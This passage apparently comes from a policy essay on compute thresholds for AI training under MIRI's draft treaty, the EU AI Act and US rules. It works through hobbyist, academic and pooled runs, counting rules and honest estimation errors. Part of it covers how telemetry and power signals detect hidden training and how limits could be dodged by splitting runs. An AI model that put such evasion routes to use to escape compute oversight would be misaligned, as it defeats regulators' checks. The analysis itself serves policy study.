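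The training times for gaming cards are rough estimates. Khandelwal and colleagues also estimate that eight RTX 3090s could train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in 30 days, but by the usual formula, that training requires more arithmetic than the cards could do in 30 days at the peak speed the paper gives for them.

The survey is small, and it reached people through social media and academic chat groups. Two larger studies have since produced similar figures. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined thousands of papers and surveyed 229 lead authors. The median paper used four chips, and most projects used one to eight. A typical project lasted 123 days. Four A100s running nonstop for that long would perform about half of 10^22 operations, and real projects leave their chips idle for much of the time.

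Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. They calculated the speed of the largest set-up in each paper by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each. The median speed rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four A100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a set-up with the 2020 median speed would take almost nine years to perform 10^22 operations, and one with the 2025 median speed would take 232 days.

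The best-equipped laboratories matter most here, and averages don't show how much computing power they have. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number of chips, 11.7% reported nine or more. Over the whole period, the best-equipped 5% had at least 6,048 trillion operations per second of computing power, enough to reach 10^22 operations in under seven weeks. Some of those papers had company authors, who tend to have more hardware.

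Both studies probably understate what researchers use. Chen and colleagues could calculate the capacity for only 38.5% of papers, because the rest left out the type or number of chips. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers, and 46% of those authors had used more chips than the paper stated. Some had left out experiments that didn't make it into the final version. Newer surveys are hard to find. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relies on the 2024 survey for its figures on academic computing.

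Many researchers can also apply for time on a much bigger shared machine. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities have a computing cluster, and 14 academic clusters are among the 500 fastest supercomputers in the world, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Twelve clusters require outside users to submit a proposal for expert review. One respondent to the 2024 survey mentioned a Swiss system with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. At 40% utilisation, the whole system could reach 10^22 operations in 42 minutes.

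Students on ordinary courses tend to get less computing power than the research groups around them. Few German institutions say clearly that students can use their clusters for coursework, and those that do often provide a small part of the machine or old hardware. Paderborn University teaches on systems it has retired from research, and Bonn has a cluster of Raspberry Pis, which are cheap computers about the size of a bank card. Students will not reach 10^22 on either of these.

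Research groups that train language models from scratch reach 10^22 FLOP. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, took about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than TinyLlama. The European Commission cited research models of this kind as its reason for raising its own threshold from 10^22 to 10^23.

### Volunteers who pool their machines

A person can also take part in a training run above 10^22 FLOP with very little hardware. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research describes how it trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over the internet. Training covered 500 billion tokens in 40 days, which comes to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The 330 contributors could join and leave as they pleased, and most of their machines had consumer graphics cards.

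If the machines did equal shares, each contributed about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or twice as much as a $73 nanochat run. Every contributor could have stayed below 1% of MIRI's threshold even though the model's total was 2.6 times the threshold. The project would probably have exceeded the hardware limit too, because the draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together over any network. Training at that rate requires the equivalent of 19 H100s at 40% utilisation, and training over the internet is usually less efficient.

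Other pooled runs have been much larger. The biggest in 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. By April 2025 two public models had passed 10^26 FLOP, so the biggest pooled run used somewhere around 10^23 FLOP.

The largest public example from 2026 is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. According to its Hugging Face page, it was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the level at which MIRI would ban training altogether. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that the model performs about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

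Anyone could join the Covenant run without approval, but the participants were not hobbyists with spare gaming cards. Just over 20 took part, each supplying around 2 × 10^22 FLOP on average. Many would have exceeded MIRI's threshold even if they had trained alone.

It is unclear who should be responsible for a pooled training run. The EU's rules apply to whoever puts the finished model on the market, so a volunteer who lent a graphics card would normally have no duties. Under MIRI's draft, someone would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP before training starts. For Pluralis-8B that would have to be Pluralis, because it chose the size of the model and the amount of text, which contributors can look up but can't change.

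Making the organiser responsible, and exempting contributors whose own share is small, would protect most volunteers, but it requires an organiser. Pluralis wants the people who supply the computing to own the resulting models collectively, and such a group might have no company or office for an inspector to contact. MIRI would have reason to worry about a general exemption for small contributors, since enough of them together could train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP.

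### Who has room to spare

In the examples here, people who fine-tune models at home or train small chatbots stay below 10^22 by a factor of between 80 and 20,000. Even if the most active home users did ten times as much, they would remain below it. A serious hobby project has a much smaller margin in practice than Karpathy's factor of 23 suggests, because only a lack of money keeps it under 10^22. A group that raises $30,000 has no margin, and neither does an academic laboratory that trains language models from scratch, although most academics use a small fraction of 10^22 in a single run.

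The main way to improve the data would be to record hours as well as chips. A run reaches 10^22 operations after about 7,000 H100-hours or 22,000 A100-hours, however many chips it uses. Hao and colleagues collected chip-hours for 281 papers, and a breakdown of those figures would show how many projects came near the threshold. More conferences could also ask for chip-hours, since Hao and colleagues found that authors report their hardware more often when a conference requires it.

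University clusters already record how many chips each job uses and for how long, so their operators could count large jobs without surveying researchers. Cloud companies could do the same for hobbyists by publishing how many individual customers rent more than 7,000 H100-hours in a year. That count would give an upper limit on how many hobbyists renting from those companies could have exceeded the threshold, though it would not separate training from other work, or one long run from many short ones.

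## Whether AI training can be told apart from other heavy computing

A record of chip-hours shows how much arithmetic a machine could have done, but not what the arithmetic was for. A law that limited the number of operations regardless of their purpose would soon catch much scientific and business computing. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second passes 10^22 operations in under three hours, and five supercomputers are at least that fast.

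### How quickly other work passes 10^22

The supercomputer speeds in this table come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a ranking based on 64-bit arithmetic. The Chinese machine LineShine still held first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

| Computing | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
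| El Capitan (US), using a mix of precisions | 1.67 × 10^19 | 10 minutes |
| Folding@home, April 2020 | About 2.4 × 10^18 | 70 minutes |
| LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 76 minutes |
| A film studio with 1,000 RTX 5090s | 1.05 × 10^17 | 26 hours |
| Graphics chips at Germany's climate computing centre | 6.7 × 10^15 | 17 days |
| The 500th-fastest supercomputer | 2.7 × 10^15 | 44 days |

Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, grew rapidly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The film studio is an invented example that assumes the cards run at their top speed for 32-bit numbers. Real rendering would be slower, but rendering a film can take months.

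Bitcoin mining uses whole-number arithmetic, so it involves no FLOP, but Executive Order 14110 counted whole-number operations too. In 2025 the Bitcoin network made about 10^21 guesses per second, each of which took thousands of operations, so it would have passed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in under two minutes.

A training threshold set at any level does not cover any of this work, because none of it trains a model. Raising a limit on all computing from 10^22 to 10^24 would let LineShine run for about five more days before reaching the limit.

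### What counts as training an AI

MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". A gradient-based method calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce that error. Many scientists use such methods in work they would not call AI.

Fitting a curve to measurements is the simplest case. A physicist who adjusts ten numbers until a curve matches the data is optimising parameters, but the draft describes parameters as controlling how information passes through a neural network, and this curve doesn't use one. The fit also takes very little computing, roughly 6 × 10^10 operations for a thousand passes over a million measurements.

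Weather forecasting raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Before each forecast, many weather centres use a gradient-based search to find the state of the atmosphere that best matches recent observations. The search involves huge numbers of variables and runs on a supercomputer. It falls outside the draft only because the model is made of physical equations instead of a neural network.

That exclusion may not last, because MIRI wants its definition of AI to cover methods not yet invented. It reasons that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to find another route to superintelligence. The draft therefore defines AI as a system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in the world. If MIRI also removed the reference to neural networks, weather centres would have to argue that forecasting does not require any of these.

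A spam filter learns from examples, so it counts as AI, and building one with a neural network is a training run. Training a filter with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of email would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of MIRI's lower threshold, so the developer would not be caught. In its commentary, MIRI concedes that its definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and says the definition shouldn't apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

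Scientific neural networks can be much bigger. A climate emulator is a network trained to imitate a slow physical simulation, and its training clearly falls within the definition. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a similar network for weather, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Assuming 40% utilisation, that comes to 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, just short of the threshold, so a model trained with slightly more compute would need approval.

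Under MIRI's draft, developers would have needed approval to train some protein models but not others. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP and falls below the threshold, while xTrimoPGLM, one of Hooker's examples, exceeds it at about 6 × 10^23.

The draft says that research in climate modelling and drug discovery is "permitted and encouraged", but this exempts such work only from the research ban, not from the limits on training. A laboratory working on proteins could face severe consequences for exceeding those limits, because the draft assumes that any unauthorised AI development above them is an attempt to build superintelligence. The EU avoids this problem by exempting models that perform only a narrow task.

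### Rules that cover the machine itself

The cluster limit in MIRI's draft applies whatever the chips are used for. The German climate centre would need at least a hundred chips of the H100's generation to reach the speed in the table, over six times the 16 that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. According to the draft's commentary, there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so the limit covers any cluster that could train or run AI.

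According to TOP500 (2026), the LineShine supercomputer achieved its record speed using only CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. Yet on a test that mixes high- and low-precision arithmetic, it performed 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second, which matches the top 16-bit speed of 8,000 H100s.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the owner of such a machine to register it and accept continuous checks. Inspectors could install cameras, measure its power use, require a declaration of each job and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't be sure that nobody was training AI on it, the owner would have to switch it off.

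The agreement's technical body could also limit a machine's speed, its network connections or the precision of its arithmetic, to make prohibited training easier to rule out. Some of these limits would harm ordinary science. In a weather simulation, each computer handles one patch of the atmosphere and must keep exchanging results with its neighbours, so a slow network would delay the whole forecast. A ban on low-precision arithmetic would hurt scientists who have learned to use it. The El Capitan supercomputer, for example, runs 9.6 times faster on a mixed-precision test than on a 64-bit one.

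MIRI proposes lighter checks for some sites, depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how secret their work is. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. In its commentary, MIRI focuses mainly on armies and intelligence agencies, and acknowledges that countries might see unequal treatment as unfair. A weather centre would have a good claim to lighter checks, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence the centre would need.

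Moving a small cluster to a monitored data centre would be hard for a laboratory whose computers process data from a microscope or telescope as it arrives, although MIRI doesn't consider such moves too burdensome.

The draft also calls for countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, which would mean splitting up many existing data centres. MIRI itself doubts whether this is worth the inconvenience.

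Executive Order 14110 set a much higher trigger. Companies had to report a cluster only if it met all of these conditions:

- its machines were in a single data centre
- the network connecting them was faster than 100 gigabits per second
- it had a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second "for training AI"

That speed is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. MIRI also requires chips to meet only one of its conditions, so chips in the same place count as a cluster even if their network is slow.

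The words "for training AI" could mean that the order covered only clusters intended for AI, or that companies should calculate a cluster's speed using the kind of arithmetic AI needs. The second reading would include scientific machines, but very few could have been fast enough to reach the threshold. The best measured result for the supercomputer El Capitan is a sixth of the threshold, although its theoretical top speed is higher.

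In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept the 10^20 figure and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The rule never took effect. Under it, the owner of a scientific supercomputer caught by mistake would only have had to send the government information, while the same mistake under MIRI's draft would bring inspectors.

### Signs that a machine is training AI

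Numerical precision can help distinguish AI from traditional scientific computing, since AI mostly uses 16- or 8-bit numbers and scientific computing uses 64-bit ones. But the difference is shrinking as scientists adopt mixed precision. Precision is even less useful for telling training from inference (running a finished model). MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers.

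The type of chip is even weaker evidence of AI training, because physicists and AI developers often buy the same hardware. In June 2026, 277 of the 500 fastest supercomputers had accelerators, chips designed for large amounts of parallel arithmetic. Of those 277, 107 used Nvidia chips from the H100's generation.

Network traffic is more informative. When many chips train one model, they repeatedly combine their results, which produces heavy traffic in a regular pattern. Film rendering usually produces much less, because different machines can work on different frames. Weather simulations also send a lot of data between machines, so a monitor has to look at the pattern of the traffic as well as the amount. External traffic helps too, since a chatbot service constantly exchanges messages with its users and a training run mostly doesn't.

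In each training step, a chip runs the model forwards and backwards, then updates the parameters. During the update it spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw falls briefly before the next step. Inference has no backward step or update, so a monitor can recognise training from this repeating pattern in power draw without seeing the model or its data.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests another way to tell training from inference. Training repeatedly changes the model's parameters in memory, while inference does not. Hardware to detect these changes could take up to three years to develop.

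### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies already collect much of this information to run their business. Their bills record which chips a customer rented and for how long. The companies monitor power use and network traffic to keep their machines working, and some also record how busy each chip is. Their contracts and security systems normally prevent them from looking at a customer's code or data.

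A cloud company can rule out most customers from their bills alone. An H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed would need about 1,400 hours to perform 10^22 operations, MIRI's lower threshold. Anyone who has rented fewer H100-hours than that can't have reached the threshold on those chips, whatever they were running. If a customer has rented more, a large training run was possible, but the bill doesn't show whether it happened. The company then has to ask the customer or look at the other signals.

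A company can also check a customer's description of a job against the job's power use and network traffic. This is less intrusive than reading the code, but the customer still has to explain what the computing is for.

### How accurate the tests are

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a program that recognises training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. They collected the readings once a second on nine models of chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. The other computing they compared with training included physics simulations, film rendering and cryptocurrency mining, and they also took readings from idle chips.

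The program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training but mistook 3.06% of everything else for training. The second figure covers both AI inference and non-AI work, so it doesn't show how often the program would mistake a physics simulation for training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one ordinary type of job out of the program's examples and tested it on that job, it was right 97.6% of the time on average. This is a fairer guide to how it would handle a scientist's unusual software.

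The program judged 30-second stretches of readings. A simulation that runs for a day contains 2,880 of these, and at the measured rate the program would mistake about 88 of them for training. A sensible monitor would combine many stretches before raising an alarm, but this won't remove every mistake, because a simulation that resembles training will probably keep doing so.

In a separate test, described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip. They made five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did other work. From the electrical current alone, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including for language models it hadn't seen before.

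That result is less reassuring for scientists because the non-AI work consisted of an idle chip and 24 small test programs that each repeated one operation, such as sorting numbers or copying data. Several were building blocks of neural networks, run on their own. A real climate model switches between many operations and waits for data from other machines. Rahman and Tajdari used more realistic programs, but on no more than eight chips at a time, and neither team tested a simulation spread across hundreds of chips.

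Checking a chip against its owner's declaration creates a different problem, because it can flag ordinary computing that the owner has not declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that learns what a set of declared AI jobs looks like and flags anything else. It flagged every sample of non-AI computing, and a version calibrated on a single kind of AI work also flagged idle chips. This may suit a data centre that has promised to run only a few approved models. At a university, it would raise an alarm whenever a researcher started a new simulation, unless the university had declared that job and supplied examples of it.

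### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, 100 of whom are training AI models, and it checks each customer once with the accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari measured. Now suppose it instead uses its bills to find the 500 customers who have rented more than 1,400 H100-hours, 20 of whom are training models, and checks only those 500.

| | Everyone checked | Only large customers checked |
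|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 10,000 | 500 |
| Training a model | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 99 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 303 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 75% | 43% |

The program correctly classifies 97% of the customers who aren't training models, but they outnumber the others so heavily that checking everyone produces three false alarms for every correct one. Looking at the bills first removes 95% of the false alarms, along with 80 customers who are training models too small to matter.

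The company could also set the program to flag only the clearest cases, which would reduce false alarms but miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that cloud companies would probably prefer this setting, while a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms. Even a correct flag doesn't show that anyone has broken a rule, because the customer may have used those hours to train several small models.

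A false alarm does a film studio little harm if it only leads to an email. If the cloud company suspends the studio's account while it investigates, the studio could miss a deadline. The threshold affects how often false alarms happen. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, the company would only need to check customers who rent at least 14 million H100-hours, or about 6,500 chips for three months. Few customers rent that much, so the company could simply call them.

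## How someone could cross a line without meaning to

When a cloud company asks a large customer how much compute a model has used, the answer depends on what the customer includes. Besides the final training run, the customer may have abandoned some attempts, tested dozens of settings and used another model to write training text. If the law counts that work and the customer doesn't, an honest estimate can be far too low.

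### What goes into the total

For the 10^23 line, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 line, it also counts most other computation that makes the model more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses a single definition, which covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters.

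| Computation | EU, 10^23 line | EU, 10^25 line | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and abandoned experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Unclear |
| Searches for the best settings | Not counted | Probably not counted | Counted if "large-scale" |
| Synthetic data from another model | Apparently not counted | Counted unless the data are public | Unclear |
| Trial answers in reinforcement learning | Unclear | Probably counted | Probably counted |
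| The original developer's training | Separate rule for modifiers | Counted, with a separate rule for modifiers | Not counted |

The Commission's guidelines exclude experiments from the compute count if they helped only by teaching people something. This exclusion covers an abandoned model, but the guidelines don't address a run that crashes and restarts from its last saved copy. The updates made after that copy are lost, so they arguably contributed nothing to the finished model. A developer who estimates compute from chip-hours would still count them unless they subtracted the lost time.

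MIRI applies its thresholds to each training run but does not define where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose a hobbyist trains one model over ten weekends, using 2 × 10^21 FLOP each time. If the weekends count as one run, the hobbyist has used twice the 10^22 FLOP threshold, even though each weekend used only a fifth of it. MIRI would presumably add the weekends together, since otherwise anyone could evade the limit by training in instalments.

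Before the main run, developers often train small models to compare hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. The AI Office's consultation draft of April 2025 excluded this work by name. The final version instead excludes work that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", which fits a researcher comparing charts better than software that picks the settings automatically. It is therefore unclear whether automated tuning counts, but this matters only near 10^25, because the other thresholds count only compute that updates the final model's parameters.

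MIRI counts "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as training, but doesn't define "large-scale". Suppose a university group plans a run of 3 × 10^21 FLOP and first tests 40 settings at 2 × 10^20 FLOP each. If the tests count as training, the group's total rises to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and it might need inspectors under MIRI's proposal. The EU would count only the 3 × 10^21 FLOP from the planned run.

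Synthetic data can make an even bigger difference. Suppose the group has Llama 3.1 405B generate 20 billion tokens, keeps the better half and trains a 1-billion-parameter model on it. The training takes only 6 × 10^19 FLOP, but generating the text takes 1.6 × 10^22. Toward the 10^25 line, the Commission would count the compute used to generate all the text, including the discarded half, unless the data were public. It would not count the training of Llama itself. On a literal reading of MIRI's draft, generating the text wouldn't count, because it doesn't change any parameters, but MIRI doesn't address the point directly, so the group couldn't be sure.

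In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from every answer, counting the writing adds a third to the total. If it learns from only one answer in 16, the writing takes over five times as many operations as the learning.

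The Commission doesn't mention these trial answers. They resemble private synthetic data, which suggests that they count towards 10^25. It is unclear whether they count towards 10^23, because that depends on whether writing an answer "directly" contributes to an update. Developers don't have to count the training of any separate model that scores the answers. MIRI names reinforcement learning as a kind of training run, so the answers probably count there too.

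### Modifying someone else's model

Most people who fine-tune a model use less compute than its original developer did. MIRI ignores the original developer's compute and counts only the new training. The European Commission compares the two. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission expects a change that large to significantly alter the model's abilities or risks. It chose a share instead of a fixed amount because training on the same text takes more compute when the model is larger.

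A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute can use a fallback threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The AI Office first proposed a threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the basic duties, however large the original model was.

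Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, that would take about 170 H100-hours.

| Rule | Line for this model (FLOP) | How many times the hobbyist's total |
|---|---|---|
| EU consultation draft, basic duties | 3 × 10^21 | 12 |
| MIRI, approval needed | 10^22 | 41 |
| MIRI, further training banned | 10^23 | 410 |
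| EU final rule, if the original's compute were unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 14,000 |
| EU final rule, one third of the original | 1.3 × 10^25 | 52,000 |

The hobbyist stays below every threshold. Under the consultation draft, training on 1.2 billion tokens would have been enough to cross the threshold, and a small company might train on that much text from its own archive. Under the final rule, it would take about 5 trillion tokens. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the final threshold as quite high, with few modifications expected to meet it for now. Someone who crosses it has to document only their own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, they take on the full systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

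The final rule is less clear about models just below 10^25 FLOP. If someone adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24, an increase of only 2%, the combined total passes the systemic-risk threshold. The AI Office's draft would have made that person responsible if they knew, or should have known, the original figure. The final guidelines dropped this provision, but under their annex the cumulative total still includes the compute used to produce any existing parameters. The one-third rule probably protects the modifier, because it determines whether they count as a provider at all.

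### How estimates go wrong

Even when the rule is clear, people can miscalculate their compute. One research model in the AI Office's examples took 35,000 A100-hours. At the 56% utilisation given in its documentation, that is 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. If its developers had guessed 20%, the bottom of the usual range, they would have calculated 7.6 × 10^21 and believed they were under 10^22.

Another mistake is to count the training text once when the model is trained on it many times. One model in the European Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who counted the tokens only once would get 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP from the formula, less than a tenth of MIRI's threshold.

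Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, tend to produce the opposite error. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure in MIRI's draft. Counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, six times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office told developers to use active parameters. The final guidelines use total parameters but limit the formula to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer who overlooks the word "dense" could report a model that is far below the threshold, or give up on training it.

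Confusing FLOP with FLOP/s is potentially the worst error, because it grows with the length of the run. Someone with 16 H100s who mistook a limit of 10^22 total operations for a limit on speed would think their machines were 600,000 times too slow to reach it, when they could pass the actual limit in about a week.

The table shows how large a planned run would have to be before each mistake carried it over 10^22.

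| Mistake | Real total compared with the estimate | Planned run that would reach 10^22 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming 40% utilisation when the chips achieve 60% | 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| Assuming 20% when they achieve 60% | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^21 |
| Leaving out trial answers when the model learns from one in 16 | 6.3 times | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Counting text once when the model reads it 164 times | 164 times | 6.1 × 10^19 |

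Karpathy's larger hobby model used 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP, so no plausible error about utilisation could have taken it to 10^22. Forgetting to count repeated text could make an estimate wrong by that much, but a hobbyist with $800 to spend would still run out of money long before reaching 10^22 FLOP.

An accident is more likely at a university that owns its chips and pays no hourly bill. If a group there planned to use 5 × 10^21 FLOP and underestimated by a factor of two, it would reach the 10^22 threshold. That error is larger than the Commission's 30% tolerance, but even a group within the tolerance could go over with an estimate as low as 7.7 × 10^21. MIRI requires an estimate before any run above 10^22 but doesn't say how accurate it has to be.

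### What happens after an honest mistake

A developer who wrongly believes a model is below 10^23 has some time to find the error, because the EU's basic duties usually begin at release. The systemic-risk rules leave less time. The European Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main training run and to keep checking it if the estimate is below 10^25. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that they will cross it, whichever comes first, so a careless developer can miss the deadline before noticing that the model has crossed the threshold.

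To rebut the presumption of systemic risk, the developer has to supply evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. If the developer never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative, and the duties then apply retroactively from when the model crossed the threshold.

The AI Act allows fines only when a developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer would have a good defence if they had kept a careful written estimate of their compute, but not if they had never tried to count it. This standard seems fairer than punishing every error, and it works better than requiring proof that the developer knew they had crossed the line, which would reward people for not checking. The AI Office also promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", which suggests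 a small developer would get a letter before a fine.

A mistake could still lead to a fine years later. The EU's draft procedure from October 2026 sets a five-year time limit on fines, but any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Developers would be wise to keep their compute calculations for ten years.

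California's SB 53 grades its penalties more explicitly. Civil penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and apply only to large developers. A small group that crossed 10^26 operations by mistake would have duties under the law but would not face these penalties.

Warnings from cloud companies could prevent many accidental crossings. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor MIRI's articles on training and chips require these warnings. A company could automatically email any customer who had used 1,400 H100-hours, the minimum for 10^22 FLOP. It wouldn't need to know what the customer was doing, and a film studio could ignore the message. A customer who was training a model and carried on after the warning could no longer claim to have crossed the line by accident, which would make a rule based on negligence easier to apply. The warning wouldn't reach people who own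 their chips, and it could miss those who divide their work between several companies or lend one machine to a pooled run.

### Presuming the worst

MIRI's draft treats accidents much more strictly. Developers need approval before training starts, so a run that turns out larger than planned breaks the rules as soon as it passes 10^22, with no grace period to correct it. The draft also says that unauthorised development beyond its training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". It provides no way to disprove this assumption about a person's intentions, whereas the EU lets a developer disprove what it presumes about a model.

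A student group could plan a run of 8 × 10^21 FLOP, misjudge its utilisation and finish at 1.1 × 10^22. Its model would probably be about as weak as TinyLlama, but under the literal wording the group would count as trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity.

If the authorities found the run while it was still going, they would have to halt it and report it to the agreement's technical body, which could let it resume. That is a reasonable response to an accident. The draft leaves any penalty for the students to each country. It does call for countries to punish banned research in proportion to its severity, and MIRI's commentary adds that those penalties may need to be severe.

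The presumption could matter more in a dispute between countries. As a last resort, the draft would allow governments to use sabotage, seizure or military force against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" that break its rules. Under the presumption, the student group's run would automatically count as having that aim. Any action would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and a country accused of breaking the agreement would have five days to explain itself. Bombing a university over a small chatbot would be disproportionate, and the students would have to rely on that limit for protection because they would be presumed to be aiming for ASI.

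MIRI has two reasons to be strict. A government caught running a secret project would call it a mistake, and disproving that could take longer than finishing the project. MIRI also wants to prevent someone from creating superintelligence by accident, so good intentions don't make a run safe. Both reasons support stopping a run before asking why it happened, and the duty to halt already does that. At the 10^22 threshold, presuming that people crossed the line on purpose would usually be wrong, and it would give those who discovered their own mistake a reason to hide it.

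The draft could treat small accidents differently without giving up much safety. It already requires each country to create a secure way to report "inadvertent discoveries" in banned research, and MIRI could extend this to training runs. The draft could also reserve the presumption for runs above 10^24, or for people who continue after a warning.

A two-week notice period like the EU's would be safe only for small clusters. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s would add about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, or 2% of the banned level. A developer with 10,000 H100s could pass the banned level in just over a day, so would have to stop at once.

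## Whether a fixed line stays clear of ordinary machines

A fixed threshold can also catch people who have made no mistake, because ordinary computers get faster while the number in the law stays the same. This happened repeatedly in the 1990s under US restrictions on exports of powerful computers.

### Supercomputers on the desk

The American limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a score calculated from a computer's design. The government wanted to keep machines that could help design weapons away from certain countries, and from 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in Tier 1 faced almost no restrictions, while countries in Tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limits caused most of the argument.

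| Date announced | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
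| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |

These figures come from a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Two Bureau of Export Administration rules, *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), confirm the 1999 and August 2000 limits. Between 1996 and 2002, the Tier 3 limit doubled about every 15 months. A typical new desktop in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the 1996 limit and all scored at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer.

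Until September 1993, a lower limit of 12.5 MTOPS applied to general exports, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). That was only about twice the score of a PC with Intel's 386 chip.

In 1999, US export limits caught a personal computer, Apple's Power Mac G4. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The President could raise that figure, but had to send Congress a justification and wait six months. In July 1999, President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500. Apple began selling the G4 that autumn, and although it had only one processor, it exceeded the old limit. Until the new limit took effect in January, the old one kept the G4 out of more than 50 countries, according to *Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (2000). IBM had the same trouble with its Aptiva home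 computers.

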